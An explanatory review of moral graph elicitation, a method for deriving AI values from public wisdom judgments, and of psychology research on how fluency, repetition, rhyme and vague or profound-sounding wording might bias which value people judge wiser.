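# How wording and framing affect which moral value people judge wiser

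## What are people asked when they judge one value wiser than another?

Moral graph elicitation is a way to work out which human values an AI system should act on. People state their values to a chatbot and then judge which values are wiser in a given context. The result is a moral graph, a network of values whose arrows represent the majority's judgments. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) set out the method in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* and tried it on 500 Americans. All three belong to the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, and an OpenAI grant funded the trial.

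A company that wants to shape a chatbot's behaviour usually pays people to compare its answers, or writes a short list of principles (a "constitution") and has a language model grade answers against it. Klingefjord and colleagues find such principles too vague to settle hard cases. One of their examples is "The AI should be fun", from a public exercise in drafting a constitution. They wanted more detailed guidance, with the public still having the final say.

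In a moral graph, the deciding factor is a wisdom judgment, which is a person's answer to whether one value is wiser than another in a given context. People can only judge a value through a description of it, and the description's length, tone and imagery might sway their answer, as well as its meaning. How much these can sway the answer depends on what people see and what question they answer.

### From conversation to card

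Participants in the case study chose one of three scenarios, each a message that someone might send to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he sits at his computer instead of doing his homework. In the third, someone asks for a description of the weapons the January 6th rioters used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked each participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

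People tend to open with a rule or a slogan, so the chatbot may follow up by asking what they look for in similar choices, what good thing the rule protects, when they themselves lived by the value, or what somebody they admire would pay attention to. These questions are meant to produce a list of "attentional policies", the team's term for the criteria a person attends to when choosing. Only some criteria count as part of a value. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend might want a place that is open and that allows intimacy. Intimacy counts because it is part of what the person cherishes in the friendship, but the restaurant being open is merely useful.

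Another prompt turns the qualifying criteria into a values card with a title, a short summary and a bulleted list of things to attend to. About 97% of participants got a card, and the median participant finished the whole process in 15 minutes.

The language model writes the card and can add wording of its own. Klingefjord and colleagues chose to print one complete interview, with a participant who began by saying that abortion would be murder. The resulting card, "Religious Adherence", includes an item about feelings of loyalty and blessing, though neither word appears in the conversation before it. The participant approved the card ("Yes exactly") and objected only that it should apply to Christians alone. In this one case, then, a person accepted the model's phrasing as their own.

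### One card for many people

Many participants say roughly the same thing, so the system merges their cards to avoid filling the graph with near-duplicates. It keeps a pool of canonical cards, which starts empty. When an interview ends, the system writes a card for the participant but does not show it yet. It first searches the pool for cards whose lists are close to the new card's in an embedding space, a numerical map that places texts by meaning. The system then uses a language model to check whether any of these cards describes the same value. If one does, the participant sees that canonical card and says how well it fits. If none does, the new card joins the pool.

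A canonical card represents all participants whose values the system judged to be the same, and it uses the wording written for the first of them. The case study ended with 85 canonical values for 500 people, or about six people per card, though some cards represented many more. In 60 conversations about the abortion scenario, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and 22% of those conversations (about 13) led to a single card, "Informed Autonomy", which later rose to the top of the ranking. If a different one of those thirteen participants had gone first, the card might have had a duller title or a warmer list, and everyone who later voted on the value would have been judging that text instead.

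The matching step offers little protection, because the system compares only the lists and ignores the title and summary. If the model happens to write a striking title for the first participant's card, everyone later matched to that card gets the same title without any check on its wording. Participants can say whether the canonical card represents them, and nearly all said it did, but approving a description of one's own value is different from weighing it against the description of a rival value.

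### The definition of "wiser" and the question people answer

Klingefjord and colleagues say a person considers value A wiser than value B for a context if, having learned to choose by A, that person no longer needs to choose by B there. They describe two ways this can happen. A may clarify what was really important about B, an idea they take from the philosopher Charles Taylor. Or A may balance B against other things that matter, an idea they take from the philosopher Ruth Chang. For instance, if honesty and tact conflict, a value that shows when to put one before the other would be wiser than either.

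Many changes fail this test. In the team's view, a parent who moves from sparking a child's curiosity to fostering a healthy family has only shifted focus, because the two values serve different goods and neither makes the other unnecessary.

Participants read a transition story, which is a generated account of a fictional person who used to live by one value and now lives by another. They also see the values cards for both values. They then say whether the person became wiser, answering yes, no or not sure. Each participant does this for three stories, which the system picks because they are close to the participant's own value. *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier Meaning Alignment Institute report on the same run, stresses that participants are not asked which value they like more.

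That precaution is sensible and probably helps, but the question still differs from the definition. The definition concerns only content, namely whether anyone who chooses by value A still needs value B. The everyday word "wiser" is looser, and a reader might apply it to a value that is merely better worded. Klingefjord and colleagues concede in a footnote that their stories make it more likely, but cannot guarantee, that voters mean "wiser" in the team's sense.

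An arrow enters the graph if a majority agrees that one value is wiser than the other in that context. The Meaning Alignment Institute's earlier report describes a stricter rule, under which the team removes an arrow if a substantial minority thinks it points the other way, or if the answers are spread too widely over four options (wiser, less wise, a parallel concern, unsure). Of 71 candidate arrows with enough votes, the team dropped only 2 because people disagreed about the direction. The later paper has three answer options and a final graph of 100 arrows, so the two accounts do not quite match, though both report strong agreement.

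Five hundred participants with three stories each make at most 1,500 judgments, an average of about fifteen per arrow or fewer. With so few judgments, wording that changed the answer of one reader in ten would rarely reverse a lopsided result, but it could easily decide a close one.

Agreement among voters does not rule out an effect of wording. Everyone who votes on a pair reads the same two cards, so if one is more attractively written, it pulls them all in the same direction and the result looks like consensus. A filter that removes contested arrows would keep this arrow.

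The team ranks the values with PageRank, an algorithm first devised to rank web pages. It scores a node by how many arrows lead to it and how high the scores are of the nodes those arrows come from. If some people judge A wiser than B and others judge D wiser than A, the votes for A over B also count in D's favour. An undeserved arrow low in the graph can therefore raise the scores of values further up that nobody compared with the value the arrow starts from.

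### Content and presentation

People may judge one value wiser than another because of its content or its presentation. Content is what a value tells a person to attend to. Presentation is everything about the value's description that could change without changing its content, including the title, the length, the images, the order of the items, and the use of plain or grand words.

The method already contains a rough test of whether two cards have the same content. The system merges them only if the language model finds that someone following one card's list would pay attention to exactly the same things as someone following the other's, and that both cards have about the same level of detail. The team therefore treats specificity as part of a value's identity. This is defensible, but it leaves the line between content and presentation open to dispute, since one can usually add detail to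 a description without anybody feeling that the value has changed.

In a recorded talk on the method, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord tells the audience to ignore the title and description at the top of a card, which are generated and "not super important". He treats only the list as the value. This is reasonable for deciding whether two people share a value, and the matching step does the same. But voters judging which value is wiser see the whole card and aren't told to ignore the title and description, so that wording may affect their judgment.

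The wording of a value varies even between the team's own publications. In the 2024 paper, one criterion from the abortion scenario is to help the girl find people in her life "with more wisdom and life experience". *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) retells the case with a very similar criterion, which refers to "trusted mentors with more life experience". The two are nearly a paraphrase pair, meaning two wordings of one value that are meant to differ only in presentation. The first version might do better in a vote on which value is wiser because it contains the word "wisdom".

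### Discipline against curiosity

Klingefjord and colleagues print one pair of cards in full, from the parenting scenario in the context "When motivation is an issue". The values are "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity", and each card describes what ChatGPT should do for the user.

| | Inspiring Discipline | Igniting Curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 6 words: inspire and instil discipline | 18 words: spark genuine curiosity in the user, and help the user do so for others |
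| Number of items | 4 | 3 |
| Length of the list | 25 words | 24 words |
| What the items name | Examples, role models, strategies, a sense of achievement | Moments, signs, opportunities |
| Imagery | Hardly any | Fire and light: "igniting", "spark", eyes that "light up" |
| Tone | Dutiful; "discipline" or "disciplined" in every line | Warm; "genuine" twice, and "passions" |

Participants judged curiosity wiser than discipline. The team attributes this to the content of the two values. In their account, both aim at achievement and personal growth, and someone who moves from discipline to curiosity comes to see that curiosity achieves these aims more effectively. Curiosity therefore clarifies what was important about discipline, as the definition requires.

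The table suggests that the cards' wording is another possible explanation. The losing card reads like a staff handbook, while the winning card describes "the user's" face, which a parent will picture as the child's. The lists are almost equal in length, so the amount of text in them is an unlikely cause. But one summary is about three times as long as the other, although Klingefjord calls that part of the card unimportant. The story that accompanied the cards also favored the winning card by repeating its image. Its narrator is exhausted by discipline until a chat about astronomy makes the narrator's own eyes light up.

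In the appendix, the team calls the losing value "instilling discipline" in one place and "inspiring discipline" in another, and a parent could feel rather differently about the two phrases.

Either explanation, or a mixture of the two, could account for the vote. Content probably influenced it, since many parents would say that a curious child needs less pushing, however the cards were phrased, but the result alone can't show by how much. To find out, someone would have to rewrite the discipline card so that it keeps its four things to attend to and adds a picture of its own, such as a boy's pride on finishing something hard, and then repeat the vote with new participants.

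### How far the design guards against wording

The designers also saw a related risk, that people would answer in slogans, and much of the interview is meant to get past them. *Our Tech*, Meaning Labs' description of the same kind of interview and cards, claims that the interview double-checks against "finding a value that just sounds good". Even if this check succeeds, it ensures only that somebody really holds each value, and one such value may still sound better than another when people vote.

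The common format is a more relevant safeguard. The Meaning Alignment Institute argues that the two values in a story have roughly the same granularity because every value passes through the same articulation process. This is an advantage over free text, where one person might submit three words and another a paragraph. Discipline and curiosity went through that process too, but their cards still had different images and a different tone.

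Klingefjord and colleagues list the bias of the language model that writes the stories among the limitations of the case study, and they say more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway participants. They don't say this about the wording of the cards, but the same doubt applies, because participants read the cards and story together and give a single answer.

In an extra step, participants saw six cards, some from the scenario they had chosen and some from the other two, and selected those that it would be wise to apply in their own scenario. They picked cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the other two 38.3% of the time. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations. They may be right, especially as the system had chosen the six cards for their closeness to the participant's own value. But participants would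 also have picked both kinds of card about equally often if they were choosing the ones that sounded wise, with little thought for the scenario.

The method's designers had changed it little by December 2025. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman and colleagues present it as an early example of "thick models of value", meaning representations that specify what a value is and how it is structured. In the second step, participants still judge whether a person who switches from one value to another has grown wiser, given the situation. They contrast thick models with "values-as-text", where anybody can submit any string of words, and object that unstructured text lets in slogans, social pressure and manipulation along with the values. The structure of a card keeps some of that out, but voters still read text, and the main discussion reports no test of the cards' wording. The paper does list, as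 an open question, how to tell genuine moral assistance by an AI agent from subtle manipulation.

### Has anyone tested wording directly?

To test the effect of wording directly, researchers would write the same value in two ways, pair each version with the same rival value, and ask people which value is wiser. A short search of preprints and the open web up to late 2026 found no study that did this, though two come close in different ways. The search did not cover PubMed, the index of biomedical research, so a psychology experiment of this kind may exist.

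*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) reports an experiment that did reword values. The researchers gave AI coding agents written statements of one of two values, openness or conservation, and measured the agents' scores. They also rewrote each statement as rules of duty, as outcomes to bring about, and as virtues of character, keeping the same commitments and the same three-bullet format. Agents with any version of openness scored higher on average than agents with no values, but each rewrite scored below the original. The duty version lowered the average from 571,927 to 559,659, a statistically significant drop of about 2% (p = 0.024). The drop was also significant for the outcome version, but not for the virtue version. None of the conservation rewrites differed significantly from the original.

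So restating a value can sometimes slightly change what a language model does with it. This is weak evidence about wisdom judgments, because the outcome was a score for code and no person compared anything. Every rewrite was also longer than its original, and the researchers say they cannot attribute the changes to framing alone. Anyone who tries the same thing with values cards will face that problem too, because changing the tone of a text without changing its length takes some effort.

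*Wording effects in moral judgments* reports a study that varied the question put to people. Online participants responded to 15 moral vignettes, including the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it at the cost of another life. Each participant judged the acts using one of four adjectives: "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". For half of the sample, the word "morally" came before the adjective. People were more willing to call an act wrong or inappropriate than forbidden or blameworthy, and they rated disgusting acts as more acceptable when the question included "morally". The effects were small. This is mildly reassuring for moral graph elicitation because it suggests that choosing "wiser" over a near synonym may matter little, though none of the four adjectives expresses praise and no participant compared two options.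 The vignettes were the same for everyone, so the study does not test the case that matters most for values cards, in which the question stays the same and the description changes.

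## Do values seem better when their description is easy to read or familiar?

Psychologists have often kept the question the same and changed the description, usually by making a text easier to read or by showing it to people more than once. They explain the results by processing fluency, the felt ease of reading, understanding or recalling something. Ease makes a statement seem truer, but the experiments on moral judgment don't support a simple rule that it also makes a value seem wiser, and some suggest the opposite.

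### How ease turns into a judgment

On the standard account, text that is easy to process gives readers a faint sense of ease, usually without their knowing why. When they then judge whether a statement is true or a product is good, they take that ease as evidence that it is. In a non-moral example from Song and Schwarz (2010), people who read exercise instructions in Arial, a plain font, estimated that the exercise would take 8.2 minutes, while people who read the same instructions in a difficult font estimated 15.1 minutes. The second group seems to have mistaken the effort of reading for the effort of exercising.

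Researchers disagree about why people judge things more favorably when they are easy to process. One view is that ease is slightly pleasant in itself. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* (Yoo, Jasko and Winkielman, 2024) reviews the evidence for this, including the finding that easily processed stimuli increase activity in the muscle people smile with. Another is that people have rough theories about what ease means, such as that familiar things are easy to process, and apply whichever theory suits the question.

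These views can lead to different predictions about values. If easy reading is simply pleasant, an easy description should make any value seem better. But a value described in hard-to-read prose may seem hard to live by, much as the exercise seemed hard to do, and some readers will think better of a value because it is demanding.

Stump, Rummel and Voss (2021), in *Is it all about the feeling*, tested whether pleasant feelings help explain why repetition makes people believe statements more. They told some participants, falsely, that images flashed too briefly to see might be affecting their mood, so these participants could attribute any good feeling to the images. Repetition raised their belief in statements less than it did for other participants, which fits the first view. But Stump and colleagues cite another experiment in which positive and negative information gained equally from repetition,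 so the role of feeling remains unsettled.

### Print, wording and repetition

A text can be easy to process in different ways. Perceptual ease comes from its appearance, such as the font and the contrast between letters and background. Linguistic ease comes from common words and simple syntax. Familiarity comes from having encountered the text, or the idea in it, before.

How easy a text is to read depends on the reader as well as the text. Schwarz (2021) points out that ease varies with eyesight, knowledge, culture and native language, so one reader may stumble over a word that another pronounces easily. An ornate values card may therefore put off voters with weaker English but not others. If so, its wording would affect which voters favor it.

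In *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) directly compared perceptual ease with familiarity. Participants read 28 trivia statements and rated how interesting each one was. They then saw 56 statements, half new and half paraphrases of those they had read. For example, "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag" was paraphrased as a sentence that began with Brobdingnag and used mostly different words. The researchers printed half the statements in each group in high contrast and half in low contrast. In the first experiment, 264 people rated either how true or how pretty each statement was. In the second, 102 people saw each statement for five seconds and learned only afterwards whether to judge how true or how pretty it was.

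The table shows how far each kind of ease raised the average rating on a six-point scale.

| Rating | Familiar content, compared with new | High contrast, compared with low |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, first experiment | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Truth, second experiment | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Prettiness, first experiment | No reliable difference | 1.00 |
| Prettiness, second experiment | 0.16 | 1.28 |

Familiar content mattered most for judgments of truth, while contrast mattered most for judgments of looks. Vogel and colleagues conclude that people rely more on the kind of ease that seems relevant to the question. If that extends to judging which value is wiser, which is a question about content, the font of a values card should matter less than how easily a voter grasps its meaning. Participants also found an idea more credible when they had met it before in almost entirely different words, so a value may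 benefit from familiarity even if voters have never seen its card.

### Why surprising ease matters more

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, a tendency called the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated it in 1977 with unfamiliar statements, and Stump and colleagues count more than fifty replications since then. In the usual procedure, participants read a list of statements and later rate the truth of a second list, which mixes some of the old statements with new ones.

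The mixing is essential. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, argue that people respond less to how easy something is than to whether it is easier than they expected. They compare this to lifting a barbell made of light plastic, which feels strikingly light to someone expecting a heavy weight but not to someone who lifts light things all day.

In one experiment, people rated repeated statements as truer only if new statements appeared alongside them. When every statement on the second list was a repeat, the effect disappeared. The repeats were unlikely to have become harder to read, so participants probably just had nothing to contrast them with. A meta-analysis of 51 studies by Dechêne, Stahl, Hansen and Wänke also suggests that contrast matters. The gap in perceived truth between old and new statements on the second list was larger than the rise in the old statements'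 ratings from the first list to the second, which suggests that new statements lose credibility by comparison.

Similarly, people rated a statement with high visual contrast as truer than a low-contrast one only if its contrast differed from that of the statements just before it. Wänke and Hansen helped to run much of the research they review, and they don't claim that constant ease never matters. But their account explains a good deal, and it applies directly to any task in which people compare two texts. When a voter reads a plain card next to a convoluted one, the difference makes the plain card's ease noticeable.

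Ease of processing may not fully explain what people believe, even for trivia. Vogel and colleagues describe an experiment by Unkelbach and Rom in which participants first read that Othello was Verdi's last opera. They then processed the claim that Falstaff was his last opera more quickly, but believed it less. Unkelbach and Rom argue that people judge a statement by how well it agrees with what they have in memory. Vogel and colleagues reply that the experiment measured speed, when the relevant kind of ease is how readily the meaning fits with existing knowledge. On either account, reading about one value could help people read about a rival value more quickly and still make them think less of the rival.

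### Wrongdoing in easy and difficult print

Laham, Alter and Goodwin (2009), in *Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer*, extended this research to moral judgment. Each participant read six descriptions of moral violations, three in a format that was easy to read and three in one that was hard. According to *The Deceptiveness of Sin* (2009), a blog post that quotes the study's method, the violations included a punch in a bar, a teacher burning the Australian flag and a family eating its dead dog. Participants judged a violation less wrong when its description was easier to read than the earlier ones, compared with when it was harder. The researchers attributed the difference to easier reading softening the judgment, rather than to harder reading making it harsher.

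In *Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer?*, Nadarevic and Kroneisen (2020) ran five studies with 694 people in total and could not reproduce the effect of reading ease on how wrong an act seems. They varied the background of the text in two studies, the font in another two and the spaces between words in the last, and they included breaches of convention as well as of morality. The participants' emotional responses to the scenarios, however, strongly affected how wrong they judged the acts to be.

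Grolleau, Mzoughi and Wright (2022), in *Fluency and the perceived ethicality of corporate social (ir)responsibility*, found the opposite of the original result. In three experiments, people judged corporate wrongdoing less unethical when its description was hard to read. The effect appeared only in participants who scored high on moral relativism. The researchers think difficult print makes readers deliberate, which dampens their first emotional reaction. They acknowledge that other researchers have challenged the claim that difficult fonts make people more analytical.

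They found that ease of reading made no difference to how ethical responsible corporate behavior seemed to people. This null result is more relevant to values cards than any of the findings about wrongdoing, because a values card contains only things that somebody considers good.

Two further studies do report effects of font. *Disfluent fonts lead to more utilitarian decisions in moral dilemmas* (2018) describes an experiment in which people favored the best overall outcome more often (the utilitarian answer) when dilemmas were in a hard-to-read font, but only if the difficult dilemmas came before the easy ones. Outside morality, Díaz-Lago and Matute's *A hard to read font reduces the causality bias* (2019) found that hard-to-read print made people less likely to see a cause where there was none.

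These studies make it seem unlikely that font affects wisdom judgments. Two of them have opposite results, one has a result that depends on the order of the blocks, and the most direct attempt at replication failed five times.

### Repeated wrongdoing seems truer but less wrong

The evidence for repetition is stronger. In *The Moral Repetition Effect*, Effron (2022) reports seven experiments in which 3,301 participants judged a transgression less severely after reading the same description of it several times. The effect was small. In the two experiments most similar to the later field study, repetition lowered ratings of how unethical an act was by about 3 points out of 100.

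For their field study in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron texted 607 Americans five headlines a day for 15 days and asked them to rate how interesting each one was. Some headlines were false reports of corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. On day 16, participants rated eight of these false reports and eight new ones. They had seen each repeated headline between 2 and 16 times, counting the final survey.

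Repetition made participants rate the wrongdoings as slightly less unethical, at 79.4 out of 100 against 80.9 for new ones. It also made them rate the headlines reporting those wrongdoings as more likely to be true, at 51.1 against 47.3, a change more than twice as large.

Pillai and colleagues attribute the milder judgments mainly to anger. People felt less angry about wrongdoings they had read about repeatedly, and those who felt less angry judged the acts less harshly. Repeated acts also seemed less unusual, but this had a smaller influence on judgments. The researchers caution that this kind of statistical analysis cannot prove causation, but fading anger is a plausible explanation, consistent with the role of emotion in the font replications.

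Each additional view had less effect than the one before. On the fitted curve, doubling the number of views, whether from one to two or from eight to sixteen, lowers the unethicality rating by about 0.55 points and raises the truth rating by about 1 point.

*Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*, a separate study, supports the moral half of this result. It used an updated and larger set of false headlines and again found that repetition weakened people's condemnation of them. The study was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved its plan in advance.

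People judge a familiar misdeed less harshly, but that may not mean a familiar value will seem wiser. If the judgments soften because strong feelings wear off, repetition should also dull the appeal of a noble value. A card that moved someone on first reading may not move them on the third. Repetition might then make a value more credible but less inspiring, and these experiments don't show which effect would matter more in a judgment of wisdom.

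### Is ease a fair guide?

Relying on ease can lead to error, but Wänke and Hansen allow that it may also be rational, because ease can give people information about the world. The psychologists Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach have defended a version of this argument for truth. They argue that people encounter true statements more often than false ones, so a statement that feels familiar is more likely to be true.

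Familiarity is evidence that a claim is true only if people recognise true claims more often than false ones. Suppose that half of the claims in some field are true, and that a reader recognises 40% of the true ones but only 20% of the false ones. Two thirds of the claims the reader recognises will then be true, so if they know nothing else about a claim, they do better by trusting familiarity than by tossing a coin. If the reader recognised 40% of both kinds, familiarity would not help them tell true claims from false ones.

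Some evidence suggests that people learn from experience to judge statements that are easy to process as more likely to be true. In an experiment by Unkelbach that Vogel and colleagues describe, participants were first trained with easy print paired with false statements and difficult print with true ones. Afterwards they judged repeated statements as less likely to be true, which reverses the usual effect. But when Silva and colleagues later varied print and repetition at the same time, participants applied the reversed rule to print and still took repetition as a sign of truth.

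*Judging Truth*, a review of how people decide what to believe, likewise treats inferences from base rates, meaning how common true claims are among the claims people encounter, as the most fundamental kind. People can correct these inferences when facts show them to be wrong, as when someone trusts a familiar but false train time and misses the train.

The argument is much weaker for values. It would require people to recognise a larger share of the wiser values than of the less wise ones. There is some reason to believe this, because values that serve people well may get passed on, and a maxim that has survived for centuries has not harmed everyone who followed it. But parents, schools and employers also repeat values that suit themselves, so an employee may have heard a lot about loyalty for reasons unrelated to its wisdom. People also rarely discover that a value is bad as quickly as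 they discover that a train time is wrong.

Familiarity poses a further problem for moral graph elicitation, whose designers define becoming wiser as outgrowing an earlier value. A person who has grown wiser in this sense will often have lived with the less wise value for longer, so familiarity may bias them toward the wrong card.

When software shows one card more often than another because of how it selects pairs, the extra exposure is not evidence that the card's value is wiser. This is true even if familiarity gained in ordinary life is a good guide. The voter feels the same ease either way and cannot tell where it came from.

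### What unequal ease would do to a vote

Repetition affects readers individually, so a card that a hundred people have each seen once is not familiar to any of them, however prominent it is in the graph. Each participant in the 2024 case study had only three stories, so no card could come up very often in one person's votes.

However, participants did know their own value well. They had just discussed it in the interview, and the stories they judged were close to it. Vogel and colleagues' findings on paraphrases suggest that the content of any card resembling this value should feel easy to understand, even in unfamiliar words. This would probably make the card seem more credible, and perhaps more likeable, since Wänke and Hansen report that repetition also increases liking when old and new items appear together.

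Ease would not explain every tilt towards a participant's own value. People have reasons for holding their values, and Yoo and colleagues argue that wanting a particular conclusion can override ease altogether. Timing may also limit the effect. Stump and colleagues cite a study that found no illusory truth effect when people had already judged the truth of the same statements ten minutes earlier. A typical session in the case study was not much longer than that, so a participant who saw the same card in two stories would be in a similar situation.

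The effects reported for repeated wrongdoing give a rough idea of how much repetition might affect a vote between two values. The field study's effect was 0.12 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 55 people in 100 would lean one way and 45 the other. Suppose repetition shifted wisdom judgments by the same amount, in either direction, and fifteen voters each answered yes or no about a pair of equally good values. The favored value would win a majority about 65% of the time instead of 50%. With the effect of 0.25 standard deviations from the two laboratory experiments, it would win about 79% of the time. But if 80% of voters already preferred one value, an effect of either size would hardly ever change the result.

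Ease of reading leads to a different prediction, that a plainly written card should benefit most when it follows several convoluted ones, because its ease then comes as a surprise. A voter who has just read two dense stories could therefore judge a pair of cards differently from a voter who sees that pair first. Font and layout give no card an advantage if they are the same on every card, and the failed replications suggest that small inconsistencies would do little harm.

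## Do well-turned or profound-sounding phrases pass for wisdom?

A sentence can also persuade readers by sounding good or seeming deep. Most experiments on this use aphorisms and inspirational quotations. Many of these offer advice on how to live, so they resemble values cards more than trivia or news headlines do.

### Rhyme

McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999), in *The Keats heuristic*, tested whether a saying seems more accurate when it rhymes. They took 30 rhyming aphorisms that nobody in a pilot test remembered encountering and made two non-rhyming versions of each by replacing one of the rhyming words with a synonym. "Woes unite foes" became "Misfortunes unite foes" and "Woes unite enemies". Sixty students each read 10 originals and 20 altered sayings, with only one version of any saying. They rated each saying from 1 to 9 for how easy it was to understand and how accurately it described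 human behavior.

The rhyming versions averaged 6.38 for accuracy, against 5.15 and 5.33 for the two non-rhyming versions. All three were about equally easy to understand, with averages of 7.06 for the rhyming versions and 6.83 and 7.11 for the others, so clarity can't explain the higher accuracy ratings. The researchers then asked whether aphorisms that rhyme describe behavior more accurately than those that don't, and all 60 students said no.

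That question was about rhymes in general, so the students weren't denying that rhyme had affected their own ratings. But they weren't applying a rule they believed in. If an elicitation tool asked voters whether elegant wording is a sign of wisdom, they would probably say no just as sincerely, and we would learn little about their votes from the answer.

Some of the difference may arise because awkward rewording made the sayings less convincing. For example, "Great spenders are bad lenders" became "Great spenders are bad loaners", though "loaner" is rarely used for a person. The pilot participants saw no difference in meaning between versions, but a sentence can keep its meaning and still sound wrong. Awkward phrasing would matter for values cards too, since they can easily be awkward even though they almost never rhyme.

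A bigger limitation is that McGlone and Tofighbakhsh left out sayings that were value judgments, because they thought people might hesitate to call these accurate or inaccurate. Values cards consist largely of such judgments. A few remained on the list, including "Anger restrained is wisdom gained" and "It is best to be still to realize one's will", but the students rated them as descriptions of how people behave and were never asked which was better to live by.

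The effect on values could be larger or smaller. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh think people fall back on the sound of a message when they lack the knowledge or motivation to examine it. Few facts can settle whether curiosity is wiser than discipline, so sound may influence people more. But a participant in moral graph elicitation has just spent several minutes thinking about a value of their own, and is probably more motivated to examine what they read than a student rating thirty proverbs for course credit.

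In a second study, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), the same two psychologists again found that rhyming sayings seemed more accurate than altered versions that didn't rhyme. For example, "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" seemed more accurate than a version ending in "unmasks". The advantage shrank when the researchers cautioned participants to distinguish a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning. Such a caution may be a useful safeguard, since it apparently helps readers separate the two, at least partly.

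### Mirrored sentences

Both rhyme studies come from the same pair of researchers, but another team has tested a different figure of speech. In *Beauty and truth, truth and beauty*, Kara-Yakoubian, Walker and colleagues (2020) studied antimetabole, the repetition of key words in reverse order. An example is "Success is getting what you want. Happiness is wanting what you get." The plainer version, "Success is getting what you wish. Happiness is wanting what you receive," removes the reversed repetition but means much the same.

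In three of four studies, with 797 participants altogether, people rated the mirrored sentences as significantly more accurate than their paraphrases. But the differences were tiny, ranging from 0.04 to 0.20 points, or about 0.02 to 0.09 standard deviations.

In the earlier calculation with fifteen voters and two equally good values, a shift of this size would give the mirrored card a majority between 53% and 61% of the time. The rhyme study found a much larger gap of over a point, but it had only 60 participants, and some of its altered sayings were awkward. The smaller figures probably better predict the effect of a neat phrase on a values card.

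Mirrored phrasing may even deserve a little of the credit it gets, because it is hard to remove a sentence's elegance without losing some of its content. Using the same two words in both halves of a sentence conveys that one state is the other turned round, and changing the words makes this point fainter. For example, a card about honesty might include the item "truths that are kind, and kindness that is true". A plain rewrite might be "truths told kindly, and kind acts that do not deceive". Most people would accept the second as a paraphrase of the first, but the first suggests more strongly that truth and kindness depend on each other.

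### Sentences with no meaning at all

Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, avoided this problem by using sentences with no real content, taken from websites that arrange random buzzwords in grammatical order. Participants rated each sentence from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). The instructions defined profound as "of deep meaning; of great and broadly inclusive significance". Profundity in this sense is closer to wisdom than truth or accuracy is.

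In the first study, 279 students rated these sentences 2.6 on average, between "somewhat profound" and "fairly profound". About a quarter of the students gave an average rating above 3. Two later studies mixed the empty sentences with meaningful ones. The average ratings were:

| Type of sentence | Example | Third study (114 people) | Fourth study (232 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivational quotation | "A wet person does not fear the rain" | 3.05 | 3.13 |
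| Vague buzzwords | "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" | 2.72 | 2.29 |
| Plain fact | "Newborn babies require constant attention" | 1.44 | Not included |

In the third study, half of the vague sentences were real tweets by Deepak Chopra, a bestselling writer on alternative medicine. The researchers had picked especially vague ones. People in an earlier study rated such tweets as somewhat more profound than the random sentences, which may partly explain why the vague sentences scored better in the third study than in the fourth.

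The ratings may overstate how profound participants found the sentences. Four of the five points on the scale are degrees of profundity, so a polite participant who sees nothing in a sentence may still choose "somewhat". The instructions also asked participants to take a moment to think about what each sentence might mean. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that participants may assume statements in a psychology study have a meaning. Voters in moral graph elicitation have an even better reason to be charitable, because each card describes a value that somebody holds.

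Meaningful quotations were still rated higher on average. If individual differences follow a bell curve, the published figures imply that about 64% of participants in the third study and 85% in the fourth rated the real quotations above the vague sentences. A majority vote between the two types would therefore usually favor the quotations. But in the third study, the vague sentences, which had style but no content, were rated much closer to the quotations than to the plain facts.

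Pennycook and colleagues propose two explanations. Some people may rate generously. In the third study, 22 of the 114 participants found even the plain facts at least somewhat profound. Others may not notice that a vague sentence needs a second look. The researchers quote the social scientist Dan Sperber, who wrote that readers often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp".

Generous raters would barely distort a vote between two values, since they would rate both higher, but people who mistake vagueness for depth would favor the vaguer card. The evidence that people make this mistake is mixed. In the third study, participants who did better on reasoning problems distinguished more sharply between real and empty sentences (r = 0.23), but in the fourth study the correlation was weaker and not significant (r = 0.10).

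Vagueness could also affect an earlier step, when participants say whether a canonical card represents them. Pennycook and colleagues describe a 1949 demonstration in which the psychologist Bertram Forer gave every student in a class the same personality sketch, made up of vague statements from an astrology book. Each student believed the sketch was personal and accepted at least 8 of its 13 statements. People with different values might likewise approve the same vaguely worded card, which would then be taken to represent more of them than it should.

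### Names and titles

Sentences with little content seem to benefit most from context. For *Who said it?* (2020), researchers presented empty sentences and meaningful quotations alone, attributed to a famous author, or inside a short story. A famous name made the empty sentences seem more profound but had no consistent effect on the meaningful quotations.

Values cards don't carry an author's name, so this is mainly a reason not to add one. People might judge a card wiser if it quoted Gandhi, especially if the rest of the card was vague. But cards do have titles, which can have a similar effect. In experiments with abstract art, people found pictures more profound when they had a randomly generated title such as "The Deaf Echo" than when they had no title, while mundane titles such as "Canvas 8" made no difference. The effect should be weaker for values cards because, unlike a picture, a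 card has a list beneath its title that voters can read and check.

### Needlessly long words

If people mistook all obscurity for depth, long words should also make writing seem deeper. Many writers seem to think they do. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) reports that 86.4% of 110 Stanford students surveyed admitted to using complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent.

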